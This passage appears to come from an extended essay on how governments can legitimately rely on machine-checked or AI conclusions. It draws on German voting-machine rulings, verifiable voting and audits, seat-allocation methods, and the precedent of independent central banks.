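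I think this is mostly right, though it makes human officials look better than they are. A clever official can find acceptable reasons for almost any decision, and a reviewing court will catch only those who do it badly. The ability to give reasons when asked also no longer distinguishes humans from machines, because a language model can write a judgment and answer any number of questions about it. But its reasons don't commit anyone until an official adopts them. She can then lose her job if they are dishonest, and she has to apply them to the next case. This supports requiring an official to adopt the reasons for each decision as her own, whether or not a machine suggested them.

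For checked conclusions, the double standard may run the other way. If the regulator's chief engineer had said, after thirty years in the job, that she just knew four hundred transmitters wouldn't fit, many people would have accepted this, although neither she nor anyone else could test her intuition directly. The regulator's statement that several programs have accepted the proof is a better public reason, because it is the regulator's real reason, the owner can test it, and it restricts what the regulator may do later. If the owner finds that moving one mast would make room for everybody, and the same programs confirm it, the regulator can't then say it doesn't trust those programs.

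### What the owner and the public need to hear

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on the affected person's interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes planning around the rules that institutions apply to them and objecting when officials make mistakes. Lazar's duty of explanation is instead owed to the whole community, so that it can tell whether the right people hold power and stay within its limits.

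The regulator has to satisfy both demands, which require different things. To satisfy Lazar's, it should publish the law that gives it the power, the list of interfering stations, the proof and the names of the checkers. The owner needs to know what she could do to stay on the air. If she had known in advance that the least popular station would close, she might have merged with a neighbour. Now she may want to know whether there would be room for her station at half power, and the regulator can get her a checked answer.

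When officials can't explain each output, Abiri suggests they could instead publish stable principles about what a system is for and what it will not do, and send people a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences for them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* is more optimistic. It argues that AI can make governments easier to scrutinise by turning technical material into language that courts, legislators and the public can follow, and by drawing attention to hidden assumptions. It also proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each model and system they use, so that others can audit it.

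The value of such translations depends on what the AI system translates. If it summarises the specification, a sceptical broadcaster can compare the summary with the original line by line. But the proof doesn't show that an AI system's explanation of why the transmitters don't fit is correct, so agencies should use AI freely to explain what a checker tested and much more cautiously to explain why the result is true.

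The regulator could then tell the owner in its letter that no assignment of thirty channels works for all four hundred stations, and that she can confirm this with the enclosed program. It could admit that nobody knows of a simpler reason. It should list the ten stations whose closure would each have solved the problem, give the audience figures that led it to choose hers, and name the official who decided to use audience figures as the criterion.

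## Elections that citizens must be able to check for themselves

The regulator's letter enclosed a program that let the station's owner check the finding herself. German voters have had a constitutional right to check their elections since March 2009, when the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled on the country's electronic voting machines. The judges had to decide how much of a machine's work ordinary citizens must be able to confirm, and whether experts could do this for them.

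### Two million votes on cartridges

In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, about two million people in five states voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys on a panel that looked like a ballot paper, and a small display let her review her choices. The machine stored her vote only on a removable cartridge. When the polls closed, it added up the votes and printed the totals.

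Officials at the polling station could see that the machine had recorded as many votes as there had been voters, but not whether it had recorded a vote for one party as a vote for another. They could later print the stored votes as ballot papers and count them by hand, but this would reproduce any mistake the machine had made when it stored them.

A physicist and his father, a retired political scientist, asked for a new election in the districts that had used the machines. One of their objections concerned the checksum, a short number calculated from a machine's program. Officials compared it with the number for the approved version to check that nobody had altered the software. But the machine's own software calculated the checksum, so an altered program could have displayed the expected number. Karpen (2009), in *Einsatz von Wahlcomputern*, judged the machines neither reliable nor secure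 against forgery, and three years earlier Dutch campaigners had reprogrammed one to play chess.

### A check that needs no expert

Article 38 of Germany's constitution requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret. The constitution does not say that they must be public, but the judges derived this from Article 38 together with Article 20, which makes the people the source of all state power. Voters hand that power to representatives, and they can trust the handover only if it happens "before the eyes of the public". All the essential steps of an election must therefore be open to public scrutiny, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.

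Where a state uses voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The judges applied this to how a machine records each vote and how it arrives at the result. They did not ban voting machines. A machine could, for instance, print each vote on a slip of paper for the voter to read before she confirms her choice, and the slip could then be kept in a box for a possible recount. Or she could mark an ordinary ballot paper and a scanner could count it.

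The English version of the judgment requires that each citizen be able to "comprehend and verify" the central steps of the election. She has to comprehend whether her vote entered the count unaltered, but she does not have to understand how the machine works. The English translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), refers to citizens being able to "retrace" the voting. A voter who reads her party's name on a slip and watches the slip drop into the box has retraced that step, even if she doesn't know what a microprocessor is.

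The slip therefore works much like the flood plan's certificate, but it is easier to use, because the voter only has to look at it. Most voters will never attend a recount, but anyone may, and an official tempted to cheat could not know which polling stations would have someone watching.

### Why official testing was not enough

The interior ministry argued that experts had already checked the voting machines. Germany's national metrology institute had tested a sample machine, the ministry had approved the model, and local authorities had tried out the machines and kept them under seal. A parliamentary committee added that people may presume technology works if it has passed a special test. The ministry had refused to publish the test reports because they contained Nedap's trade secrets.

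The judges held that no amount of official testing could make up for citizens' inability to check the election. The institute had tested a sample long before anyone voted, and only specialists could judge its work. For the same reason, the judges thought that publishing the test reports or even the machines' source code would not help much. They went further than the physicist, who had wanted the code published as a way of judging the election's integrity.

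They also pointed out that forging paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one altered program could affect every machine that runs it. Voters who relied on official tests would also be trusting people with an interest in the result, because the ministry that approved the machines answers to a minister who could lose his job in the election.

The machines prevented people from spoiling their ballots by accident, avoided counting errors and gave quick results. But a machine with a paper record would have the same advantages, and the constitution doesn't require quick results. Officials usually count Germany's paper ballots within hours anyway.

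The judges made an exception to this rule for postal voting because it allows more people to take part, even though nobody can watch voters fill in their ballots at home. Nearly half of German voters voted by post in 2021. The court will accept a weaker check for the sake of another constitutional aim, but not for convenience.

### Why the 2005 result stood

Although the machines were unconstitutional, the judges did not order a new election. They weighed the violation against the interest in keeping a parliament elected in good faith. Nothing suggested that a machine had malfunctioned or that anybody had tampered with one, so they thought any effect on the distribution of seats was marginal at most. The government had also broken the rule unintentionally, at a time when the law was unclear.

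The physicist had anticipated part of this reasoning. He argued that he should not have to prove the machines had changed the result, because their design made such proof impossible. If a machine keeps no independent record, a lack of evidence against it shows very little. The court's decision is still defensible, since cancelling two million votes on a mere possibility would have wronged the people who cast them. But a check then has to be in place before the machine is used, because afterwards nobody may be able to show that anything went wrong.

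The Federal Constitutional Court can act on faults when they are visible. Some Berlin polling stations ran out of ballot papers in the 2021 election, and the court required a new vote in parts of the city, as the title of its *Bundestag elections must be repeated in 455 of 2,256 polling districts* (2023) indicates.

### Counting votes that nobody can read

The judges left open whether some other technology could satisfy the rule. The most ambitious option is cryptographic voting, which lets a voter confirm that officials counted her vote without letting anyone else learn how she voted.

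A toy example shows how people can add up votes they can't read. Three people vote on a proposal, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. Each adds a secret random number to her vote and publishes the sum:

| | Vote | Secret number | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| Ben | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Cem | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 2 | 144 | 146 |

Nobody can tell from the number 48 how Ana voted. But if the officials announce that the secret numbers add up to 144, anyone can subtract that total from 146 and find two yes votes. The officials could cheat by announcing 145, so they also have to prove that 144 is the correct total without revealing the three numbers. They can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, as a contractor could for its secret prices.

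A real system uses much stronger encryption. In a typical design:

1. The voter's device encrypts her vote and gives her a receipt, which is a short code calculated from the encrypted vote.
2. If she suspects that the device has changed her vote, she can make it reveal how it encrypted it. She then discards that ballot and votes again. The device can't predict which ballots voters will test, so it can't cheat many of them without someone noticing.
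3. Officials publish all the encrypted votes, and she checks that her code is on the list.
4. Several officials, each holding part of the key, work together to decrypt the total but not the individual votes.
5. They publish a proof that the total matches the list, and anyone can check it with a computer.

The receipt must not reveal how she voted, since otherwise she could sell her vote or an employer could demand to see it.

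Swiss Post runs an online voting system that uses some of these ideas. Voters in the cantons of Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau first used it in June 2023, and Graubünden joined them in 2024. Each voter receives a printed sheet by post with a different code for every possible choice. After she votes, her screen shows the codes for the choices the system has recorded, and she compares them with the sheet. If a virus on her computer had changed her vote, it could not display the code for her original choice. The system then shuffles the encrypted votes, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, and decrypts them. Auditors run a program to check a proof that the shuffling changed no votes.

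Federal rules that took effect in July 2022 treat online voting in Switzerland as a trial. A canton needs the federal government's permission, and may offer it to no more than 30 per cent of its voters. Nationally the limit is 10 per cent. (Swiss citizens who live abroad do not count towards either limit.)

In Germany such a system would probably fail the court's test as the judges have explained it so far. A voter can compare codes without any expertise, but she would have to trust a proof of the total that only specialists can assess. In 2019 Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the code of a version that Swiss Post had not yet used in an election. They found that whoever ran the shuffling could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed the check. Swiss Post had published the code so that experts could look for such flaws, and they found this one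 in time. But a voter who ran the checking program herself would have learned only that the proof passed.

### Auditing paper ballots

If every vote has a paper ballot, people can test a machine's count without recounting every ballot. They draw ballots at random and stop when they have strong enough evidence that the announced winner won. The statistician Philip Stark devised this method, which he called a risk-limiting audit.

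Suppose a machine reports that Smith beat Jones by 55 per cent to 45. The auditors start with a score of 1. Each time they draw a ballot for Smith, they multiply the score by 1.1, which is her reported share divided by a half. Each time they draw one for Jones, they multiply it by 0.9, which is his share divided by a half. If the score reaches 20, they confirm the result. If the ballots match the machine's report, this takes about 600 ballots on average. For example, 330 for Smith and 270 for Jones give

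1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2.

Multiplying the score by 1.1 or 0.9 is like betting a tenth of your money on the next ballot. If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to be for either candidate, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and can't borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20. If Jones really won, the bets lose money on average and the chance is even smaller. So if the declared result is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of confirming it. Statisticians call this maximum the risk limit. If the score stays below 20, the auditors eventually count every ballot by hand.

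The number of ballots depends heavily on how close the result was and hardly at all on how many people voted. With a margin of one point instead of ten, the average number would be about 60,000.

Colorado has audited its elections this way since 2017, though it mostly uses a version that needs fewer ballots because it compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. Officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose the ballots. Citizens can watch the dice, read the ballots and do the multiplication themselves. To understand why the target is 20, they must follow the argument about the gambler, which is much easier than a cryptographic proof. They still need to know that the boxes contain all the genuine ballots and no others, because the audit can't detect a box that someone swapped beforehand.

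A government could audit AI decisions in a similar way. If a system had sorted a million benefit claims, officials could draw some at random and check them by hand. But almost anyone can read a ballot, whereas judging a benefit claim takes training, and trained people sometimes disagree. Such an audit might show that the system agrees with experienced officials, but not that its decisions are correct.

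### Turning votes into seats

After the count, officials have to turn votes into seats, and the arithmetic can be surprising. The canton of Zurich uses a method developed by the German mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim. For example, two districts, A and B, have three seats each, and two parties, X and Y, compete for them.

| | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in district A | 520 | 380 |
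| Votes in district B | 460 | 440 |
| Total votes | 980 | 820 |
| Published divisor | 310 | 290 |
| District A: votes ÷ divisor | 1.68, so 2 seats | 1.31, so 1 seat |
| District B: votes ÷ divisor | 1.48, so 1 seat | 1.52, so 2 seats |

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check how many seats a party wins in a district by dividing its votes there by the party's divisor and rounding to the nearest whole number. But in district B, party Y wins two seats with 440 votes, while party X wins only one with 460.

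This happens because the method first shares out all six seats according to the parties' total votes. Party X has 54 per cent of the votes, which entitles it to 3.27 seats, and party Y is entitled to 2.73, so each gets three. If officials had instead used the same divisor, 300, for both parties, X would have won two seats in each district, four of the six in total. To give each party three, one seat has to move from X to Y. With that divisor, district B is the closer case, since X's 1.53 only just rounds up to 2 and Y's 1.47 only just rounds down to 1. Raising X's divisor slightly and lowering Y's moves that seat and leaves district A unchanged.

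So voters in district B get a slightly odd local result in exchange for a fairer overall one. Accepting that trade-off is a political choice, which Zurich made when it adopted the method.

With many districts and parties, each district needs its own divisor as well, and officials use a computer to find them all. Mathematicians have proved that, apart from ties, every set of divisors that gives each party and district the right number of seats produces the same allocation. Citizens can therefore confirm the allocation by checking that the published divisors give these seat totals.

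### Must voters understand the formula?

In 2023 the German court considered whether voters must be able to understand the rules for allocating seats. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party, and the party votes decide roughly how many seats each party gets. If a party won more local seats than its share of the party vote entitled it to, it kept the extra seats, and other parties got additional seats to compensate. By 2017 this had increased the Bundestag from its normal size of 598 members to 709. In 2020 parliament passed a law to limit this growth, partly by leaving up to three extra seats uncompensated. Members of three opposition parties challenged the law, partly because they considered its wording unclear.

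The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law by five votes to three (*The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional*, 2023). The majority accepted that voters would probably not be able to work out the details from the text alone, but did not think this made the law unconstitutional. It reasoned that the rules are addressed mainly to the officials who apply them, that a system with so many aims can't be simple, and that voters could get reliable information elsewhere, for example from model calculations that the official in charge of federal elections had published. In the full judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) declined to set a general limit on how complex electoral law may be. The majority thought that the clarity a rule needs depends partly on whether it governs the act of voting or how the result is determined. Officials must still determine the result in public,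 as the 2009 judgment requires.

The three dissenting judges thought this left voters "in the dark". In their view, people decide freely how to vote only if they can foresee how their vote might affect who sits in parliament. The law itself must make this possible, so parliament can't rely on others to explain it. They suggested that if a system is too complicated to describe in clear rules, parliament may have gone beyond its freedom to design one.

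They objected that voters couldn't say what would change if the votes were different, not that voters couldn't check the result. Being able to say this is closer to understanding. The Zurich example shows that voters can check a result without being able to predict how it would change. Suppose 169 more people in district A had voted for party X. Party X would then have been entitled to four of the six seats, and a divisor of 300 for both parties would have given it two in each district. Party Y would have lost a seat in district B, although nobody there had voted differently. A voter in district A could check this afterwards in a minute, but she is unlikely to have predicted it.

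The majority's view seems more reasonable, provided the published calculations are good. A voter who wants to know how her vote might affect the result will learn more from a calculator on an official website than from a clearer statute, which she is unlikely to read. But the dissenters are right that the information should not be optional. If parliament may pass a law that voters can't follow, somebody should have a legal duty to provide the calculator.

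Complicated rules can also have unintended effects, which is another reason to let outsiders test them. The Bundestag research note *Wahlhandlung und Wahlsystem* mentions that in July 2008 the court found a different fault in the 2005 election, which was that the seat formula could make a party lose a seat because it had won more votes. Parliament has since replaced the 2020 rules, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2024) has upheld a new procedure under which candidates who win their local contest enter the Bundestag only if their party's share of the vote covers the seat.

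### Paying for playgrounds with virtual money

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. In the usual method, each resident approves any number of projects, and the city funds the most popular ones until the money runs out. Boehmer (2024) points out in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* that this method can leave minorities with nothing.

Suppose a town has £100,000 and 100 voters. The 60 in the north all approve a playground, a cycle path and a garden, which cost £30,000 each. The 40 in the south all approve a roof for the swimming pool, which costs £40,000. The usual method funds the three northern projects for £90,000, which leaves too little for the roof.

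A newer rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter an equal amount of virtual money, here £1,000, to spend on projects she approves. The northerners' combined £60,000 pays for two of their projects, and the southerners' £40,000 pays for the roof. Boehmer considers the method provably fairer, but he worries that citizens can't easily follow or check it. In real elections it is very hard to carry out by hand, and it can have strange effects. For instance, a project that narrowly missed out might have been funded if one of its supporters had not voted.

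He proposes publishing an explanation that people can check without knowing how the algorithm reached its decision. He compares such explanations to "verification codes". The town could publish a list of who paid for what, showing that each northerner paid £500 for the playground and £500 for the cycle path, and that each southerner paid £1,000 for the roof. Residents could check that every funded project was fully paid for by people who approved it, and that no group had enough money left to pay for a losing project.

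This check is less complete than the one in Zurich, because a similar list would also have passed if the town had funded the playground and the garden instead of the cycle path. The list shows that the result treats north and south fairly, but not that officials followed the rule. If the garden had won, people who wanted the cycle path would reasonably have asked why. The town would need to announce in advance how it breaks ties. Boehmer also suggests telling citizens how close a decision was and what would have changed it.

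*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) raises a similar issue about websites where thousands of people discuss public policy. Algorithms select which proposals each person sees and summarise everyone's opinions. Grossi argues that designers should state exactly what they mean by values such as inclusion, although there is more than one reasonable definition. Until they do, nobody can check whether the algorithms have achieved those values.

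### How far the rule reaches

If governments could act only on conclusions that laypeople can check without special knowledge, they could not use hurricane forecasts. The regulator could not have closed the radio station either, because its owner has to trust the software that checks the proof, whereas a voter can read a slip of paper without trusting any software. The German judges did not propose such a general rule, and their court has accepted that voters control other institutions, such as the European Central Bank, much less directly.

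There are good reasons to be stricter about elections. The judges called them the "fundamental act of legitimisation", because every official's power traces back to them. An election is also the usual answer to Estlund's question of what makes someone boss. Voters can replace councillors who build the wrong flood walls, but if someone miscounts the votes, the people who benefit may be the ones who decide whether to look for the mistake.

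Ballot secrecy makes a wrong election result harder to detect. A voter can't tell from her own experience that the national total is wrong, because she doesn't know how other people voted. By contrast, the owner of a radio station knows when a regulator has closed it, and residents know when their homes flood. Without a check that anyone can carry out, citizens may be unable to tell a stolen election from an honest one.

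Parts of the judgment apply to other uses of AI. The judges worried that one faulty program could affect every machine, and a fault in one AI model could likewise affect every public agency that relies on it. A government that claims to have checked a conclusion should let its opponents repeat the check, which takes very little work when the check is a proof. It should arrange this before it acts, because evidence of a fault is hard to find afterwards, as it was with the 2005 machines.

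The strict rule should apply in full when AI helps to decide who holds power. Suppose an AI system redraws a country's constituencies and provides a certificate that no other map within the rules would make their populations more equal. Any citizen can add up each constituency's population, but she has to trust software to know that no better map exists. A different map, almost as equal, might have changed who won. A parliament could meet the German standard by choosing the map itself, in public, from several that citizens can check by addition, and by using the certificate only as advice.

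The rule should probably also cover some decisions that don't seem to be about elections. If an AI model with an excellent record predicted that an epidemic would peak on polling day, a government might want to postpone the vote. Even if the forecast were right and the delay sensible, ministers would be extending their own time in office because of a prediction that voters couldn't check, and voters would have to wait to vote them out for it.

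## Independent central banks as a precedent

German voters can check how officials count their ballots, but they can't vote out the committee in Frankfurt that sets their interest rates, and few of them could follow its reasoning. Most democracies have chosen to have a central bank like this. Their elected governments and parliaments agreed to the laws and treaties that keep interest rates out of politicians' day-to-day control. If that was legitimate, a democracy might be able to rely on AI conclusions in a similar way.

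### By the people and for the people

Defenders of central banks often appeal to the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy, which he took from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, mainly in elections, and output legitimacy comes from good results for them, such as stable prices. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni note in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* that Scharpf counted central banking among the tasks that every advanced democracy justifiably delegates, along with criminal prosecution and the work of constitutional courts. Scharpf later gave output legitimacy priority, arguing that people need government to reach goals that individuals, voluntary groups and markets can't.

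On this view the flood plan has some claim to legitimacy because it protects 3,600 homes, whether or not anyone at the council meeting understood it. But a claim that depends on results lasts only as long as the results do. In a paper on the euro crisis, Scharpf himself wrote that output legitimacy had failed in Europe's monetary union. In *Unelected Power*, the former central banker Paul Tucker (2018) explains why this is a particular danger for unelected officials. Voters who are angry with a government can replace it without losing faith in the system, but they cannot vote out central bankers.

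The political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a category between participation and results, which she called throughput. It covers how well an institution works internally: its efficiency, openness, accountability and consultation with the public. Good results can partly make up for little participation, and vice versa, but a good process can't make up for bad results, and a corrupt or secretive one undermines the legitimacy that comes from both. The radio regulator might have a sound proof and a clear mandate from parliament and still lose the public's confidence by hiding its list of interfering stations.

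### Do people want a say or a result?

Christoph Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale tested how much people care about participation for its own sake. Engel (2026) summarises the experiment in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Participants, mostly students, earned money by doing a tedious task and then owed 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to organisations from a list of ten, which the researchers chose so that most participants would like some and dislike others. By default a random draw picked one recipient, but participants could pay for a system in which they voted. In one version the winner took all the money, in another the three most popular organisations shared it, and in a third each organisation's share grew with its votes.

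Participants were willing to pay more for systems that gave them more influence, and they paid their tax more honestly under those systems. They seem to have paid for a vote mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of taking part. When asked which organisations they expected to win, most correctly expected other people to vote for ones they found acceptable themselves.

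We can't learn much about taxes or flood walls from small sums in a laboratory, and the experiment measures perceived legitimacy, not the right to decide. Its result also depends on the participants having similar tastes. The district nurse who wanted to protect riverside homes had no reason to expect a vote to go her way, and even less reason to expect the outcome she wanted from a system whose objective someone else had written. If people value participation because it influences results, they lose most by giving it up where they disagree about which results are good.

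### Why a government might give away a power

The usual case for an independent central bank is about the difficulty of making credible promises, not about bankers knowing more than politicians. A schoolteacher faces the same problem when she announces an exam so that her pupils will study. By the morning of the exam they have studied, and she would prefer to cancel it and save herself the marking. But if the pupils expect her to cancel, they won't study.

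A government has a similar difficulty with inflation. Employers and unions agree wages in advance, based on how fast they expect prices to rise. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, and firms hire more people and produce more. So once wages are set, a government that wants more jobs is tempted to allow a little extra inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this temptation in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the version that most textbooks use.

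Let π be inflation, in percentage points above the ideal rate, and πᵉ the inflation that people expect. Output is y, and its normal level is ȳ. Surprise inflation raises output:

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

The government dislikes inflation and would like output to be k per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes and other obstacles keep employment too low. It wants to make this loss as small as possible:

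½π² + ½λ(y − ȳ − k)²

λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Squaring the misses makes a large one count much more than a small one. The factors of one half only simplify the algebra.

Suppose wages are already fixed, so the government can't change πᵉ. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives the inflation rate it will choose:

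π = λa[k − a(π − πᵉ)]

The left side is the harm done by slightly more inflation, and the right side is the benefit from slightly more output. But employers and unions can work this out as well. They will expect whatever inflation the government is going to choose, so π = πᵉ, and the last term disappears:

π = λak

Output then equals ȳ, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, inflation is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 points above the ideal rate.

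| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero and keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| It promises zero, people believe it, and it breaks its word | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The government would be better off in the first row than in the third, but it can't get there on its own, because if people believed its promise, it would have a reason to move to the second row. Parliament can instead hand the decision to officials whose job is to keep prices stable and who don't try to push output above normal. For them k is 0, so λak is 0, and people have reason to believe them. Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that appointing someone who cares less about output would also help. If λ were 0.1, excess inflation would fall from 2 points to 0.4.

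There is some evidence for this. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation but no worse growth or unemployment. Independence may not explain the lower inflation, however, since voters who hate inflation tend both to elect governments that control it and to favour an independent bank. In 2017 Summers told Tucker that the argument for independence loses its force when inflation is too low, as it then was. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008, because it was unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and nobody would have trusted the politicians to end it.

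Whoever is right, a voter can follow the dispute. If she understands the teacher's problem, she knows why her parliament might not want ministers to set interest rates, even if she has no idea whether the right rate this month is 4 per cent or 3.5. She understands the reason for delegating, and she doesn't need to follow each decision.

An AI system is worth consulting about radio channels because it can search far more possibilities than an engineer, and a checker will catch its mistakes. That doesn't justify putting its decisions beyond politicians' reach, because a minister can take expert advice and still decide. According to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, Tucker rejects expertise as a sufficient ground for independence for this reason. The central bank precedent therefore supports an AI adviser much better than an AI authority.

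### Tucker's conditions

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* sets out the conditions under which a legislature may give power to an agency that it can't direct from day to day. Money and Banking reprints the full list. An adviser needs less justification than an independent agency, because officials can reject its advice. This difference shrinks when officials nearly always accept the advice, so it is useful to assess an AI adviser by Tucker's conditions too.

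The legislature must set a goal that people can monitor. Anyone can look up whether inflation is close to 2 per cent. Tucker contrasts this with the goals of some American regulators, such as the radio regulator's duty to provide a "fair, efficient, and equitable distribution" of services. That wording, like "protect the town from flooding", is too vague to calculate with. A legislature could instead give an AI adviser a goal that can be checked later, such as "no two stations that interfere may share a channel". If an agency has several goals, Tucker wants them ranked, so that it pursues the second only as far as the first allows. A council could ask for the plan that protects the most homes and, if several plans protect the same number, the cheapest of them.

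He also requires the objective, but not the agency's decisions, to be "broadly comprehensible to the public". The radio finding fits this well, because a broadcaster can understand the rule the proof serves even though nobody can explain the proof.

Tucker holds that independent agencies must not make big choices about distribution or society's values. Central banks themselves strain this condition. After 2008 several bought enormous quantities of bonds, which raised the prices of assets that mostly belong to richer people. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, a journal letter, argues that if central banks had to avoid distributional choices, they would have to lose their independence, which it considers as undesirable as leaving those choices unchecked. Perhaps the most we can ask is that elected politicians decide which distributional choices are big. The Regulatory Review's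 *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* similarly concludes that only politics can determine what counts as political.

An AI adviser can breach the condition without anyone noticing. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models three moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Engel reports that all four models chose to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley more often than human participants did. Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant to push someone off a bridge or give up a patient who would otherwise survive, while the other three models were not. Telling the models to reason in a particular way changed the answers of Google's Gemini considerably and those of Meta's Llama hardly at all. If an agency asked one of these models which hospital wards to close, the answer might depend on which company's model it had bought. The radio regulator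 can avoid this by asking the AI only whether the stations fit and deciding for itself which one to close.

An agency must also publish principles that explain how it will use its discretion. Tucker gives bank supervision as a bad example, because officials can't reveal a bank's condition until it has failed, so the public has to take their work on trust. Most AI companies won't publish exactly how they train their models, and couldn't explain every output even if they did. But an agency can publish its own principles for using an AI system. These could cover which questions it will ask, which checkers must accept an answer, what it will do if they disagree, and whether it will repeat the process when the company updates the model.

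Central bankers have secure jobs, so they keep to their mandate largely to protect their professional reputation, and Tucker thinks delegation works only in a society that can reward them with esteem. An AI system has no such reputation to protect, which is another reason to name an official who takes responsibility for relying on it. Tucker also prefers committees whose members each have a vote, partly because their disagreements inform the public. If all nine members consulted the same AI model, they might agree only because they had received the same advice, so perhaps some of them should consult a different system, or people.

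The legislature must be able to change the mandate, and it needs committees that can judge the agency's performance and whether the arrangement is still a good idea. With an AI adviser, the obstacle to changing the arrangement is more likely to be practical than legal. A parliament could vote to stop using the system, but if the ministry had let all its radio engineers go, nobody could assign the channels. An agency that wants to remain under democratic control therefore has to keep employing people who could do the work without the system, even if more slowly.

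### How much the public understands

Central banks have tried to explain themselves to the public for about three decades. By 2014, the short statements announcing the US Federal Reserve's decisions required 18 or 19 years of education to read, according to Rubén Hernández-Murillo and Hannah Shell of the St Louis Fed, though their measure is rough because it counts only the length of words and sentences. When Carin van der Cruijsen, David-Jan Jansen and Jakob de Haan gave Dutch households eleven statements about the European Central Bank's objectives, the average respondent judged fewer than half of them correctly.

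Even major announcements may not reach the public. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new strategy under which it would sometimes let inflation run above 2 per cent to make up for periods below it. Olivier Coibion and colleagues, who were surveying American households daily at the time, found that the number who said they had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within a few days. Those who had heard the news were no better than anyone else at picking out the new strategy from a list.

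In another experiment, Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber asked nearly 20,000 Americans what inflation they expected, gave randomly chosen groups different information, and asked again. Reading the Federal Reserve's full statement changed people's expectations by about as much, on average, as being told its inflation target in a single sentence. A newspaper article about the decision had about half the effect.

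In November 2017, the Bank of England began publishing a summary of its quarterly report in plain words and pictures. David Bholat and colleagues compared it with the traditional summary in a test on more than 2,000 people in Britain. People who read the plain version answered more questions about the report correctly. A version that related the report to everyday matters such as prices and jobs improved scores further and slightly increased trust in the Bank.

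These participants read the text because researchers asked them to, and few citizens do so on their own. Plain language is still worth using because it takes little effort, but the most useful sentence for ordinary voters is probably the one that states the goal. The Federal Reserve's target fits in one sentence, and anyone can compare it with the price of food. The flood plan's goal of protecting as many homes as possible is just as short.

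The studies also leave it unclear who holds central banks to account if so few people understand them. In practice, a few thousand economists, journalists, investors and politicians do, by reading the long version and arguing about it. Tucker requires a similar group, "a relevant community of experts outside" the agency, as a condition of delegation. Such a group could check the proof of the radio finding but couldn't criticise the reasoning behind it.

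### The German court asks for reasons

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had also ruled on voting machines, set a limit on deference in May 2020. Since 2015 the European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of government and other public bonds to raise inflation, which was then too low. Several German citizens complained that the bank had exceeded its powers. The European Union's Court of Justice had accepted the programme in 2018, but the German court, by seven votes to one, called that judgment incomprehensible and refused to follow it.

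The judges objected that the bank had not shown that it had weighed the benefits for inflation against the side effects on savers, pensions, house prices, public debt, and companies that survived only because borrowing was cheap. They gave it three months to show this "in a comprehensible and substantiated manner". Otherwise Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part. They did not hold that buying the bonds was a mistake, or that it amounted to illegal financing of governments.

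The European Central Bank discussed the side effects at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament, and in July the Bundestag declared itself satisfied. In 2021 the court rejected applications that demanded more. The European Commission considered the 2020 judgment a threat to EU law and opened proceedings against Germany. It closed them in December 2021, after the German government promised to respect the EU court's authority.

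The judges had found a real gap in the argument from results, because a central bank can hit its inflation target and still owe people an account of what its policies cost them. Tucker had complained two years earlier that the European Central Bank should have consulted elected politicians before using its powers in ways that the public and legislators had never remotely contemplated. Critics could still fairly say that a national court should not judge a European institution, and that a few weeks of paperwork did not change the bond purchases.

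Officials who offered only a checked conclusion from an AI system would do badly by this standard. Suppose a system could prove that buying €2 trillion of bonds was the cheapest way to bring inflation back to 2 per cent. Like the flood certificate, the proof would cover only what was in its specification, and that might leave out the harm to pensioners. The judges asked for reasons about this trade-off, and people have to supply those. They didn't ask the bank to show every citizen how bond purchases raise inflation, so the ruling doesn't rule out using a method that citizens can't follow.

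### A president against the Federal Reserve

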